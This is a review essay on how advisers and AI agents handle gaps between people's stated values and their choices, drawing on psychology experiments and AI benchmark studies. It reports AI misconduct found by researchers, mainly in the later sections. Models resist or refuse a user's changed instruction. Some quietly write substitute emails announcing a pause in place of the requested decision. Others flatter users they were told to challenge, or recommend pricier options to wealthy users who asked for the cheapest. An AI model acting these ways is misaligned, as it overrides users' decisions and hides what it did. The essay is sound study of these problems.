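Suppose the adviser tells the woman that she has picked job B although her weights favour job A. She might switch to A, decide that family time matters less to her than she had said, or accept the inconsistency and change neither her weights nor her choice. She might also resent the remark and become more committed to B.

The statistician Leonard Savage once reversed a preference of his own and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error. An early experiment suggested that most people would not do the same. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people two well-known puzzles about risk in which many violate a principle called independence. Under this principle, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of something else. They then presented arguments for and against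 the choices people had made, and few changed their answers.

But nobody had asked these participants whether they wanted to follow independence in general. The experimenter chose the standard, whereas in a value–choice gap the person's choice conflicts with their own standard.

### Choosing the principle first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck let people pick principles before they made any choices. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six rules of consistent choice, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One rule was transitivity, under which anyone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to choose for themselves. About 85 per cent let the rule choose, which is a fairly strong endorsement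 because people generally like to make their own choices.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken these rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the computer showed people each rule they had adopted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of their answers might determine their pay.

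| Rule | Conflicts shown | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options you would not pick anyway | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep your preference when a part common to both lotteries changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
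| Take the lottery with the better chance of a larger prize, whatever size you count as large | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 per cent as mistaken choices and the 13 per cent as mistakes in picking the rule.

The 37 per cent is harder to interpret, because people may have left a conflict alone without accepting it. The rule they most often left in conflict with their choices was also the most popular. It was adopted by 90 per cent and only requires taking the lottery that is better at every prize level. Few people can have had a considered reason for keeping the worse lottery, so many had probably not followed the explanation or could not be bothered to act on it. People showed signs of fatigue in a version where choosing for oneself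 cost $1, leaving 33 per cent of conflicts alone the first time they saw one for a given rule and 65 per cent the last time.

Some of the 47 per cent may not be corrected mistakes either. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, including one under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. Only about one participant in ten adopted any given opposite rule. When these participants saw that they had broken it, they dropped the rule 35 per cent of the time, but 20 per cent of the time they changed their choices to fit it. Part of the 47 per cent presumably also reflects people going along with whatever rule is on the screen.

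In an online follow-up with 500 people, it could account for all of the revisions. This version tested only independence and its opposite, and people changed their choices to fit either one in 31 per cent of conflicts. This was a harsh test, because independence is arguably the hardest of the six rules to understand and online participants pay less attention. Still, people who did worse on puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave way most readily, changing their choices in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropping the rule in 17 per cent. People who did better were about as likely to drop the rule (30 per cent) as to change their choices (27 per cent).

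When an adviser points out a conflict between a user's rule and her choice, some users will therefore probably change the choice to fit the rule, even when the rule is a bad one. If the woman switches to A after hearing about her weights, the switch is only modest evidence that she would want A on reflection.

### Asking whether the answers should match

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to put less pressure on people. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers differed, they showed the student both on a computer and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer,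 both or neither. The researchers also asked the same question about pairs of answers that already matched, so that the question would not signal a mistake.

The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later resolved 46.0 per cent of the conflicts by making their answers match. When the answers already matched, students changed them only 1.9 per cent of the time. The share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4 per cent at the start of the first session to 8.4 per cent at the end of the second. Some of the improvement wore off between sessions, but students still began the second with fewer conflicts than the first.

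Benjamin and colleagues also asked students for their reasons. Students who made their answers match mostly said they had made a mistake at first (46 per cent) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38 per cent). Students who kept different answers said the situations really were different (57 per cent) or that they found some of the options equally good (25 per cent). Students therefore rejected the principle in roughly three conflicts out of ten and were indifferent in a little over one out of ten. These figures measure acceptance better than Nielsen and Rehbeck's 37 per cent, because these students had to say that different answers made sense.

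Students did not get better at following one principle, that having turned down a safe investment earlier should not affect how much risk you take later. They broke it 13.9 per cent of the time at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end, after seeing the conflict repeatedly. Some of them may have disagreed with it.

Students' final answers agreed between the two sessions 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for their initial answers. The gain is small but statistically reliable. It suggests that at least some revisions brought students closer to what they wanted, because revising only to look consistent should not have raised agreement between sessions. The investments were imaginary, though, and the students were about 45 years from retirement.

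### Telling people or just asking again

People might also become more consistent without being told about the conflict. The 2026 conference abstract *Fallible but improvable* describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of moral cases. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent but looked different, and 62 per cent of the first judgements were inconsistent. Everyone then judged the cases again under one of three conditions.

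| Second round | Inconsistencies fully resolved | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately again | 38% | 37% |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 25% |
| Both on one screen, with the person's first answers and a question about their consistency | 51% | 29% |

Showing people the cases together helped them resolve inconsistencies, but also showing them their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent did not increase the share resolved. On a measure that also counted partial improvements, inconsistency fell by 48 per cent with the question and 38 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who admitted to being inconsistent were more likely to change their answers, but some admitted it and changed nothing, and others became consistent without admitting anything.

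So some of the revisions recorded by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Benjamin and colleagues might have happened if people had simply answered again. For the woman with two job offers, a side-by-side comparison of family time, pay and interest might have most of the effect of a disclosure without suggesting that she has contradicted herself.

### Values and conduct

In all these experiments, changing an answer took a click. Older studies confronted people with conflicts between their values and the way they lived.

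In the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 values. He then showed some of them that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students could compare this with their own rankings, so Rokeach called the method self-confrontation. Months later, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, invited the students by letter to join. Those who had gone through self-confrontation were more than twice as likely to respond as those who had only ranked the values, and more than a year later they still ranked equality higher than they had at first.

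In this experiment, a single session seems to have changed both a stated value and behaviour. But Rokeach also gave the students an unflattering interpretation of the gap, so the experiment tested his argument as much as the disclosure. In 1979 he worked with Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube on a half-hour television programme that confronted viewers in Washington State in a similar way. Viewers who watched without interruption later gave more money to related causes, though they may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

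*Hypocrisy induction* has people recommend a standard to others and then recall their own failures to meet it. Jeff Stone and colleagues tested this in 1994 on 72 sexually active students. Some recorded a talk urging teenagers to use condoms and then recalled times they had not used one themselves. Afterwards, 83 per cent of them bought condoms, compared with 33 to 50 per cent in the groups that had done only part of the procedure. Each group had 18 people, so the difference from the next highest group was six students. In a 1992 experiment by Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues, swimmers who had signed a poster about saving water and answered questions about their own showers then showered for an average of 220 seconds, compared with 302 for a control group.

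People can also relieve their discomfort without correcting the inconsistency. Stone and colleagues reported in 1997 that after the procedure, most students bought condoms if they could, but 83 per cent donated to a homeless charity when that was their only option. Similarly, someone whose adviser points out her overspending might go to the gym instead of spending less.

The usual explanation for these effects is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. In 2024 a team from 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants, failed to reproduce a central result from another dissonance procedure, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The study did not test hypocrisy induction, but it is a reason for caution about that method, which rests largely on small experiments.

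Counsellors take a gentler approach in *motivational interviewing*, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed in work with problem drinkers. In a step called developing discrepancy, the counsellor asks questions until clients describe for themselves how their behaviour conflicts with what they want. In 2010 Brad Lundahl and colleagues combined 119 studies of the method. Clients did 0.28 standard deviations better than people who got little or no treatment, a small effect, and 0.09 better than people who got another specific treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are for the whole method and do not isolate this step. An AI adviser that copied the step would ask the woman how job B fits with her wish for more evenings at home, and let her notice any conflict herself.

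### How the adviser puts it

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested whether a chatbot's wording affects how much reactance its advice provokes. Their 158 participants played characters whose choices conflicted with their values. In one scenario, the character has resolved to eat better after learning they have high blood pressure, but now intends to have a large fast-food meal. Participants told a GPT-4o chatbot what they intended, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what they should and should not do. The polite chatbot asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third chatbot let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, as a person might. Participants rated the messages on scales from 1 to 7.

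| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Slip and correction | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

Politeness caused the least anger and persuaded people most, though its persuasiveness score was still below the midpoint of the scale and some people found it boring. Anger was low in every group, perhaps because no real dinner was at stake.

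In Cox and colleagues' examples, the chatbot recommends vegetables or a watering can but never mentions that the person has already resolved to eat better or save water. The participants were therefore reacting to advice about what to do, and the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to a reminder of their own decision. A reminder might seem less of an imposition because the standard is the person's own, or more of one because it implies that they have failed.

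### Reflection without a change in behaviour

What people say after a confrontation can also be a poor predictor of what they do next. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven large communities on the discussion site Reddit. They wrote to users whose comments moderators had removed and a classifier had rated toxic, inviting them to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour. Of the 893 people who agreed, the researchers randomly assigned some to a control group that received no messages from the chatbot. The participants were unpaid, and the researchers could see what they posted afterwards.

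The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. In the second, it started with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive or whether they had done anything online they were not proud of.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
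| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

The broader opening seems to have worked better, but fewer people accepted the second invitation, and those who did may have been more willing to reflect. The chatbot's tone and the underlying model also changed.

Some participants promised to do better or asked for advice. But over the four weeks after the removal, the chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure, including how toxic their comments were and whether moderators removed more of them. Participants who had reflected did not improve more than those who had not.

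Foote and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or meant what they said but failed to follow through. Those who had been less toxic beforehand had fewer hostile conversations, so the chatbot may have appealed most to people who had little to change. Conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side. Some participants had no conflict between their values and their behavior. One said they enjoyed venting at strangers from behind a keyboard.

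An adviser that counted its user's remorse as success would have judged the second wave a clear improvement. But if the woman says "You're right, I should put my family first" and then signs the contract for job B, the adviser has recorded another stated value and her choice still conflicts with what she says she values.

### An agent that was told to challenge people

A chatbot can also leave people less settled than they would be without it. In 2025 Serena Soh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a four-day programme in which young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle to tackle, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this by talking with a GPT-4o agent, and the rest typed answers to nearly identical questions into an online form. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, 224 of whom finished.

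Daily surveys suggested that both formats helped, but at the end of the larger study, people who had talked with the agent were slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than people who had written alone. The standardised effects were between −0.05 and −0.07 on commitment and 0.04 on doubt, where 0 means no relationship and 1 roughly a perfect one. The agent group was also a little more flexible about careers and reported a little less sense of purpose. The added doubt might have helped some people, such as someone who had settled on law school to please her parents, but the trial did not measure whether people's plans were right for them.

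Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited the agent's behaviour in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. They checked language models against human coders, then used the models to classify all 17,930 messages from the trial. In the larger study, the agent was instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7 per cent of its messages and challenged them in 1.2 per cent. More than half the participants finished all four days without being challenged. The challenge rate was 1.1 per cent in the student version, where the instructions did not mention challenging anyone, so the instruction seems to have made no difference. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but challenges were rare by any count.

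The agent was better at following rules that could be checked by counting. For example, it kept 72 per cent of its replies within a two-sentence limit. This matters for disclosure because Nepal and colleagues define a challenge as raising a doubt, tension or counterpoint that the person has not mentioned, and telling someone that their choice conflicts with their values usually fits that definition. A developer who instructs an adviser to "gently point out conflicts" may get one that stays silent, and a user would have no way to notice. An instruction to show the user her ranking and the option it favours before accepting any job offer would be easier to check. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may challenge people more readily, but a developer would have to read the transcripts to find out.

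Participants who got more requests for a decision from the agent ended the programme with more doubt. One standard deviation more requests went with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, after adjusting for doubt at the start. The agent's praise was not linked to any outcome. The form had asked for each decision once, and the agent also asked, about ten times per person over the four days. When people avoided choosing, which they did 15 per cent of the time, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than their others (3.8 against about 4.3 on a five-point scale).

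This last link is observational. Nobody assigned the requests at random, and indecisive people got more of them because the agent kept asking until they chose, so their indecision could explain both the requests and the later doubt. It was the only one of 32 such links that held up statistically, in a sample of 107 people. Two predictions the researchers wrote down in advance also failed. One was about how many careers people would still be considering, and the other was about how torn other people's advice would make them feel.

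Even so, the finding is relevant to the policy of asking before acting. An agent that has told the woman about the conflict needs an answer before it can write to the employers, and "I don't know yet" counts as one. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for a decision once and accept a refusal to decide. They also advise against praising an option while asking someone to choose, which the agent did in nearly half of its requests.

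### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI adviser that overrides a user's choice because it conflicts with her stated values, then tells her what it did and why. In the experiments above, people learned about a conflict while they could still decide how to respond, or after they had acted themselves. None of them had to react to an agent that had already overridden their choice, for example by turning down a job they wanted.

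Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment came closest to the silent version of this policy. If the computer picked a rule for payment that the participant had adopted, that rule determined the choice, and the participant did not learn which rule it was. But participants had agreed to let a rule determine their choice, and the researchers did not study how they felt about the result.

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning agent that does something close to disclosure. Twelve graduate students used it for two weeks. Each morning it asked what they planned to do, and each evening it brought up the plan and asked how the day had gone. Over 336 conversations, students reported progress, corrected the agent's assumptions and negotiated over its suggestions, and sometimes they resisted or stopped engaging. The agent had two versions, and both included the evening follow-up,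 so comparing them cannot show whether being reminded of the morning's plan changed what students did. The agent also did not act for the students.

### When the report is wrong

All of this assumes that the adviser describes the gap correctly. It may have misread a joke, merged two conversations or stored a preference that the user was only considering. Research on *choice blindness*, people's failure to spot that someone has switched their answer, suggests that the user often would not notice the mistake.

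In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some were general principles and others concerned issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The form used a magician's trick to reverse some of the statements. When people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away, so that "forbidden" now read "permitted" beside the same rating. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were to reversed statements.

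Participants noticed 47 per cent of the reversals, including those where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three independent raters, who did not know the original answers, agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their first opinion at least once.

People were more likely to spot a reversal if they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at spotting reversals. Politically active people spotted more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles, which suggests that familiarity with a particular question helps people notice when their answer has been changed.

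The woman might therefore catch an error about how much she values family time, which she has thought about for years, but miss one about how much she values interesting work. Hall and colleagues' participants also had good reason to trust the form, because the ratings on it were their own. Users may be more suspicious of a chatbot's summary, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on that suspicion.

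A false report could do more harm than an ordinary mistake. If the adviser wrongly tells the woman that she once ranked pay last, she may accept this, explain why pay has never mattered to her and turn down a job she wanted. The adviser would then have her explanation as new evidence for its error.

Asking her to confirm the record helps less than it seems to. Suppose 10 per cent of the preferences an adviser has on file are wrong, and users confirm every correct one and, like Hall and colleagues' participants, 53 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of confirmed preferences that are wrong is then

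(0.10 × 0.53) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.53) = 5.6 per cent

so the check removes less than half of the errors. It would be safer for the adviser to show her the original message, with its date, before drawing any conclusion from it. For that, it needs to have kept the message itself and not just its own summary.

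## Tests of AI agents given statements, choices or both

An adviser that keeps the woman's original messages still has to decide how much weight to give them compared with her choices. Researchers can test this by giving AI agents a person's statements, a record of the person's choices or both, and scoring what the agents do next. Most of these tests use simulated users, because the researchers then know what each user wants.

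### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested AI agents with 267 adults in the United States. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Afterwards they made their own choices from 13 similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's later choices once from the earlier choices and once from the instructions. Participants' bonuses could depend on either set of predictions, so they had a reason to write clearly.

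| What the agent received | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75 per cent, so Claude used them well. Choices beat instructions by a small but statistically reliable margin. The margin looks larger when compared with the 65 per cent matched by an agent that knew nothing about the person, since choices added nine points to that figure and instructions added six. Two choices were enough to equal the written instructions if they came from the harder questions, but not if they came from easy ones, probably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

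People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Descriptions that Claude wrote from their choices did about as well as the choices themselves. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own instructions, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. But they record what people chose, so they do not show that people could have stated their values better with help. GPT-5.4 matched 74 per cent of later choices when it used Claude's descriptions, but only 71 per cent when it used its own.

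Results differed widely between people. Choices were the better guide for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Choices had no significant advantage among people whose answers fitted standard theory. The advantage was larger for people whose choices showed more patterns such as the common-ratio effect, perhaps because a short rule cannot express such patterns.

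Participants also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. So letting users decide whether an agent should learn from their words or their habits doesn't ensure that they get the more accurate agent.

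### When the two sources disagree

Claude made different predictions from the instructions than from the choices in 25 per cent of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both sources, Claude followed the written instructions in 67 per cent of these conflicts. GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent of the cases where its own predictions conflicted. Ellis and Huang link the difference to the companies' training methods but did not test that explanation. Two agents with the same information about the woman could therefore recommend different jobs.

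The results also imply how often each source was right in a conflict. Each question had two options, so when the predictions differed, exactly one was correct. The choice-based agent's overall lead, 3.4 points before rounding, must come entirely from these cases. If *d* is the share of conflicts in which it was right, then

0.25 × [*d* − (1 − *d*)] = 0.034

and *d* is about 0.57. When the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80 per cent of the time. A conflict is therefore a sign that neither source is much better than a coin flip, which makes it a good moment to ask. An agent that asked only in those cases, and got reliable answers, would match about 85 per cent of later choices while asking one question in four.

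All these scores count an agent as right when it matches the person's later choices. Suppose a man instructs his agent to take the lottery with the higher average payout, but he is drawn to certainty and breaks his own rule in 4 of 13 choices, both times he makes them. An agent that copied his choices could score 13 out of 13, and one that followed his rule would score 9. If he would stand by the rule on reflection, the agent that followed it serves him better despite its lower score. This is a realistic possibility, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed such choices more often than they dropped the rule.

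Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences would be unclear if the person gives too much weight to the present or wants to look good. Lotteries avoid most of this difficulty because few people want to gamble differently. The results are a weaker guide to parenting, since many people want to be a different kind of parent.

### Finding the reason behind a choice

An agent that learns from choices must also work out which feature of the chosen options mattered. Suppose a patient keeps picking doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that she values explanation or that she likes family doctors, and the specialists it recommends would depend on which it learned. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this ambiguity in *Deep Value Benchmark*.

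Each trial gave a language model between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user. In every choice, each value came with a particular surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The test question then swapped the surface features, and the model predicted whether the user would pick the tool that avoided harm but used informal language or the one that promoted justice but used formal language.

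Across more than 100,000 trials, the nine models went by the value 30 per cent of the time and by the surface feature the rest. Every model went by the value less than half the time, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because each extra choice fitted both explanations equally well. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The models did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed, so their main difficulty seems to be identifying the value.

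The benchmark measures which explanation a model assumes when the evidence fits more than one, so the 70 per cent is not an error rate. The user's choices are consistent with caring only about formality, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is consistent with many combinations of preferences and biases. The benchmark also uses a perfect correlation, which real records seldom contain, and the models tested date from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

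The result gives an adviser a reason to collect statements even when choices predict behaviour better. If every job the woman has enjoyed had short hours and was at a small company, more job history of the same kind will not show which of the two mattered to her, but one sentence from her could. *Should I State or Should I Show?* compares statements and choices as alternatives, but here a statement is useful because it explains the choices.

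Models do not always act on a user's stated preference. *Right vs. Right* (2024) tested whether older models would change their decision in a moral dilemma when the user preferred the other value. Some kept their original decision even when the user's preference was explicit. When the preference appeared only in examples, the models needed about five or more examples to pick it up consistently.

### Preferences that have changed

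A person's statement can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, first measured how often events in people's lives change their preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about 52 everyday preferences, such as food, daily routines and attitudes to risk. Each participant also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated these on a seven-point scale before and after the experience.

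After 17.5 per cent of 470 such experiences, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation in how people fill in surveys. If the figure is taken at face value, someone who has four such experiences in a year has a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.825⁴) of at least one change of this size, so a standing instruction may need checking within a year.

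The researchers used these figures to generate six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a user who liked to explore philosophical questions through Socratic dialogue becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. A language model reads the history and picks which of five replies suits her now, where one of the wrong replies suits her old preference.

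Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8 per cent of questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This could happen because the researchers had removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history, which left questions whose obvious answer was wrong.

All 25 models slightly favoured the outdated reply. It accounted for 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers on average, compared with 25 per cent if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate about preferences that had changed than about those that had not. Most of their errors therefore came from a general difficulty in using a long history to work out what a user wants.

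A smaller test, with 200 questions and newer models, gives clearer evidence about updating. The researchers kept only the relevant conversations from the history. GPT-6 Astra got 27 per cent right and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence where the user stated the change in preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. People could often infer the change from the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87 per cent of 60 cases, though they chose between short descriptions, not full replies.

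Searching the history for relevant passages made the models less accurate, because people who mention a promotion seldom say how they would now like their questions answered. An agent that searched the woman's messages for "family time" could similarly miss the one saying that her youngest child has left for university.

If that has happened, her choice of job B fits what she now values, and telling her that she is going against her values would be false. An adviser that has only the old statement and the new choice cannot tell this situation from a value–choice gap, so it should ask whether the statement still holds before it reports a conflict.

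### Preferences that do not apply

A user's current preference can also be the wrong basis for a particular answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should be used in only one of the two. In one pair, someone at a market who normally drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asks which coffee to buy. The user has plenty of credit on a wristband in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

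Eight models answered each request in two ways, by choosing from four prepared replies and by writing their own. Claude Opus 5 chose the hand-poured coffee when the user could afford it and the urn coffee when the user could not. But when it wrote its own reply to the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop. The table gives results for four of the models.

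| Model | Chose a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable reply in both | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

The scoring rules for chosen and written replies differ, so the columns are not directly comparable. But models kept overusing preferences in writing even on pairs where they had chosen correctly. Models may do better when choosing because one of the replies shown to them already sets the preference aside. A stricter instruction that distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing from 18 to 27 per cent.

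Some of the failures are debatable. A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee may really prefer to wait. A language model also judged the written replies, and the scoring left out pairs in which a reply offered two options without committing to either. An adviser that leaves the decision to the user might write that kind of reply.

The coffee drinker who settles for the urn has not acted against her values either, because she didn't have enough credit to buy what she wanted. An agent that logged the purchase as a conflict with her stated taste would be mistaken, and after enough such entries it could conclude that she doesn't care about coffee.

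### Holding users to what they said before

Agents can also use an old position to resist a new instruction. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. In two versions, the executive defended removing an employee called Alex, firmly in one and with some doubts in the other, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In another, the executive came to regret the removal, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

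GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4 of 45, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. The other four models fell in between. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote every message, so they had been reacting to the change of position rather than the staffing decision.

When an agent refuses, users at least know that it has not done what they asked. In another of Yang's scenarios, a founder discusses taking a company public, decides to keep it private and asks for an email telling the board. Of 90 replies, only 9 carried out the decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 contained an email announcing a pause or a delay instead. Writing such a substitute email is close to the policy of executing stated values silently, except that the agent acts on the founder's earlier position rather than on stated values.

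Users may not notice the substitution. Yang ran an experiment with 360 people, using scripted replies instead of a live model. All of the participants decided to withdraw an investment and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. In one group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 75 per cent sent it. Eleven of those who sent it still said their final intention was to cancel. Some of the others may have preferred suspension once they read about it, so inattention may not explain the whole 75 per cent.

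In the staffing scenario, Yang also asked each model directly whether the executive should hear anything else before acting. In 268 of 270 cases, the reply took a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 did this every time, although it had written every message without resistance. This suggests that models can describe a change of position that happens within one conversation, but differ in whether they obey, object or quietly change the work.

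### Guessing from what users can afford

Agents also have information that is neither a statement nor a choice, such as a bank email in the user's inbox. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested how such information affects recommendations in 325,000 runs with 13 models. Half of the simulated users were wealthy and half were in financial trouble, but they made the same requests for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. The agent could look up the user's finances in a profile or infer them from emails, and then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200.

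Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. This might be good service if the user has not mentioned price, since wealthy people may want a better seat, but it is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). Models seldom mentioned that a cheaper option existed or that they had traded price against something else.

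Here the agent overrides the user's statement based on a guess about what people with money usually want. The user may have a private reason for saving money, or may just dislike paying for legroom. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford. A numerical price limit left less room for interpretation and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

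Blocking access to financial details removed most of the gap, but blocking employment details increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40 per cent, apparently because the model relied more on the financial details it could still access. The users and listings were artificial, and each user made only one request, so the experiment cannot show how often real users overpay.

### Following a user's trade-offs

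A price limit is simple to follow because an option either meets it or does not. The woman's weights are harder to follow because they set how much of one good thing the adviser should give up for another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, tested whether instructions can make a model adopt such a trade-off.

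They used medical diagnosis, where the trade-off is between missing a disease and diagnosing one that isn't there. Leaving aside the option to defer, if *p* is the chance that the patient is ill, it is better to diagnose the disease when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should declare a patient ill when the chance of illness is above 20 per cent. A model that puts the chance at 30 per cent and declares the patient healthy is using a different trade-off, even if its output states this one.

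The researchers asked each model for its probabilities and its decisions separately, then calculated the costs that best explained the decisions. They repeated this after telling the model which costs to use. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout made fairly consistent decisions, but all had difficulty adopting the costs they were given and describing the costs that explained their own decisions. An adviser's claim to have given family time a weight of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

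A developer could check such an assurance by having the adviser rate thirty invented jobs and fitting weights to its ratings, as psychologists do with human judges. It would be simpler to have ordinary software do the weighing instead of the language model, since software can multiply the scores by the weights and add them up exactly, as in the opening example. The model would still have to score each job for family time, and its scores could still distort the result, but the user could see and dispute each one.

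### The adviser's own preferences

Those scores could reflect what the model favours. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026, published by the UK AI Security Institute) found that five leading models had consistent preferences when asked in two different ways. The models then advised simulated users about donations. Some users' priorities fitted the model's preferences and others' did not. All five models gave advice that leaned towards their own preferences, although nobody had told them to act on these. The researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

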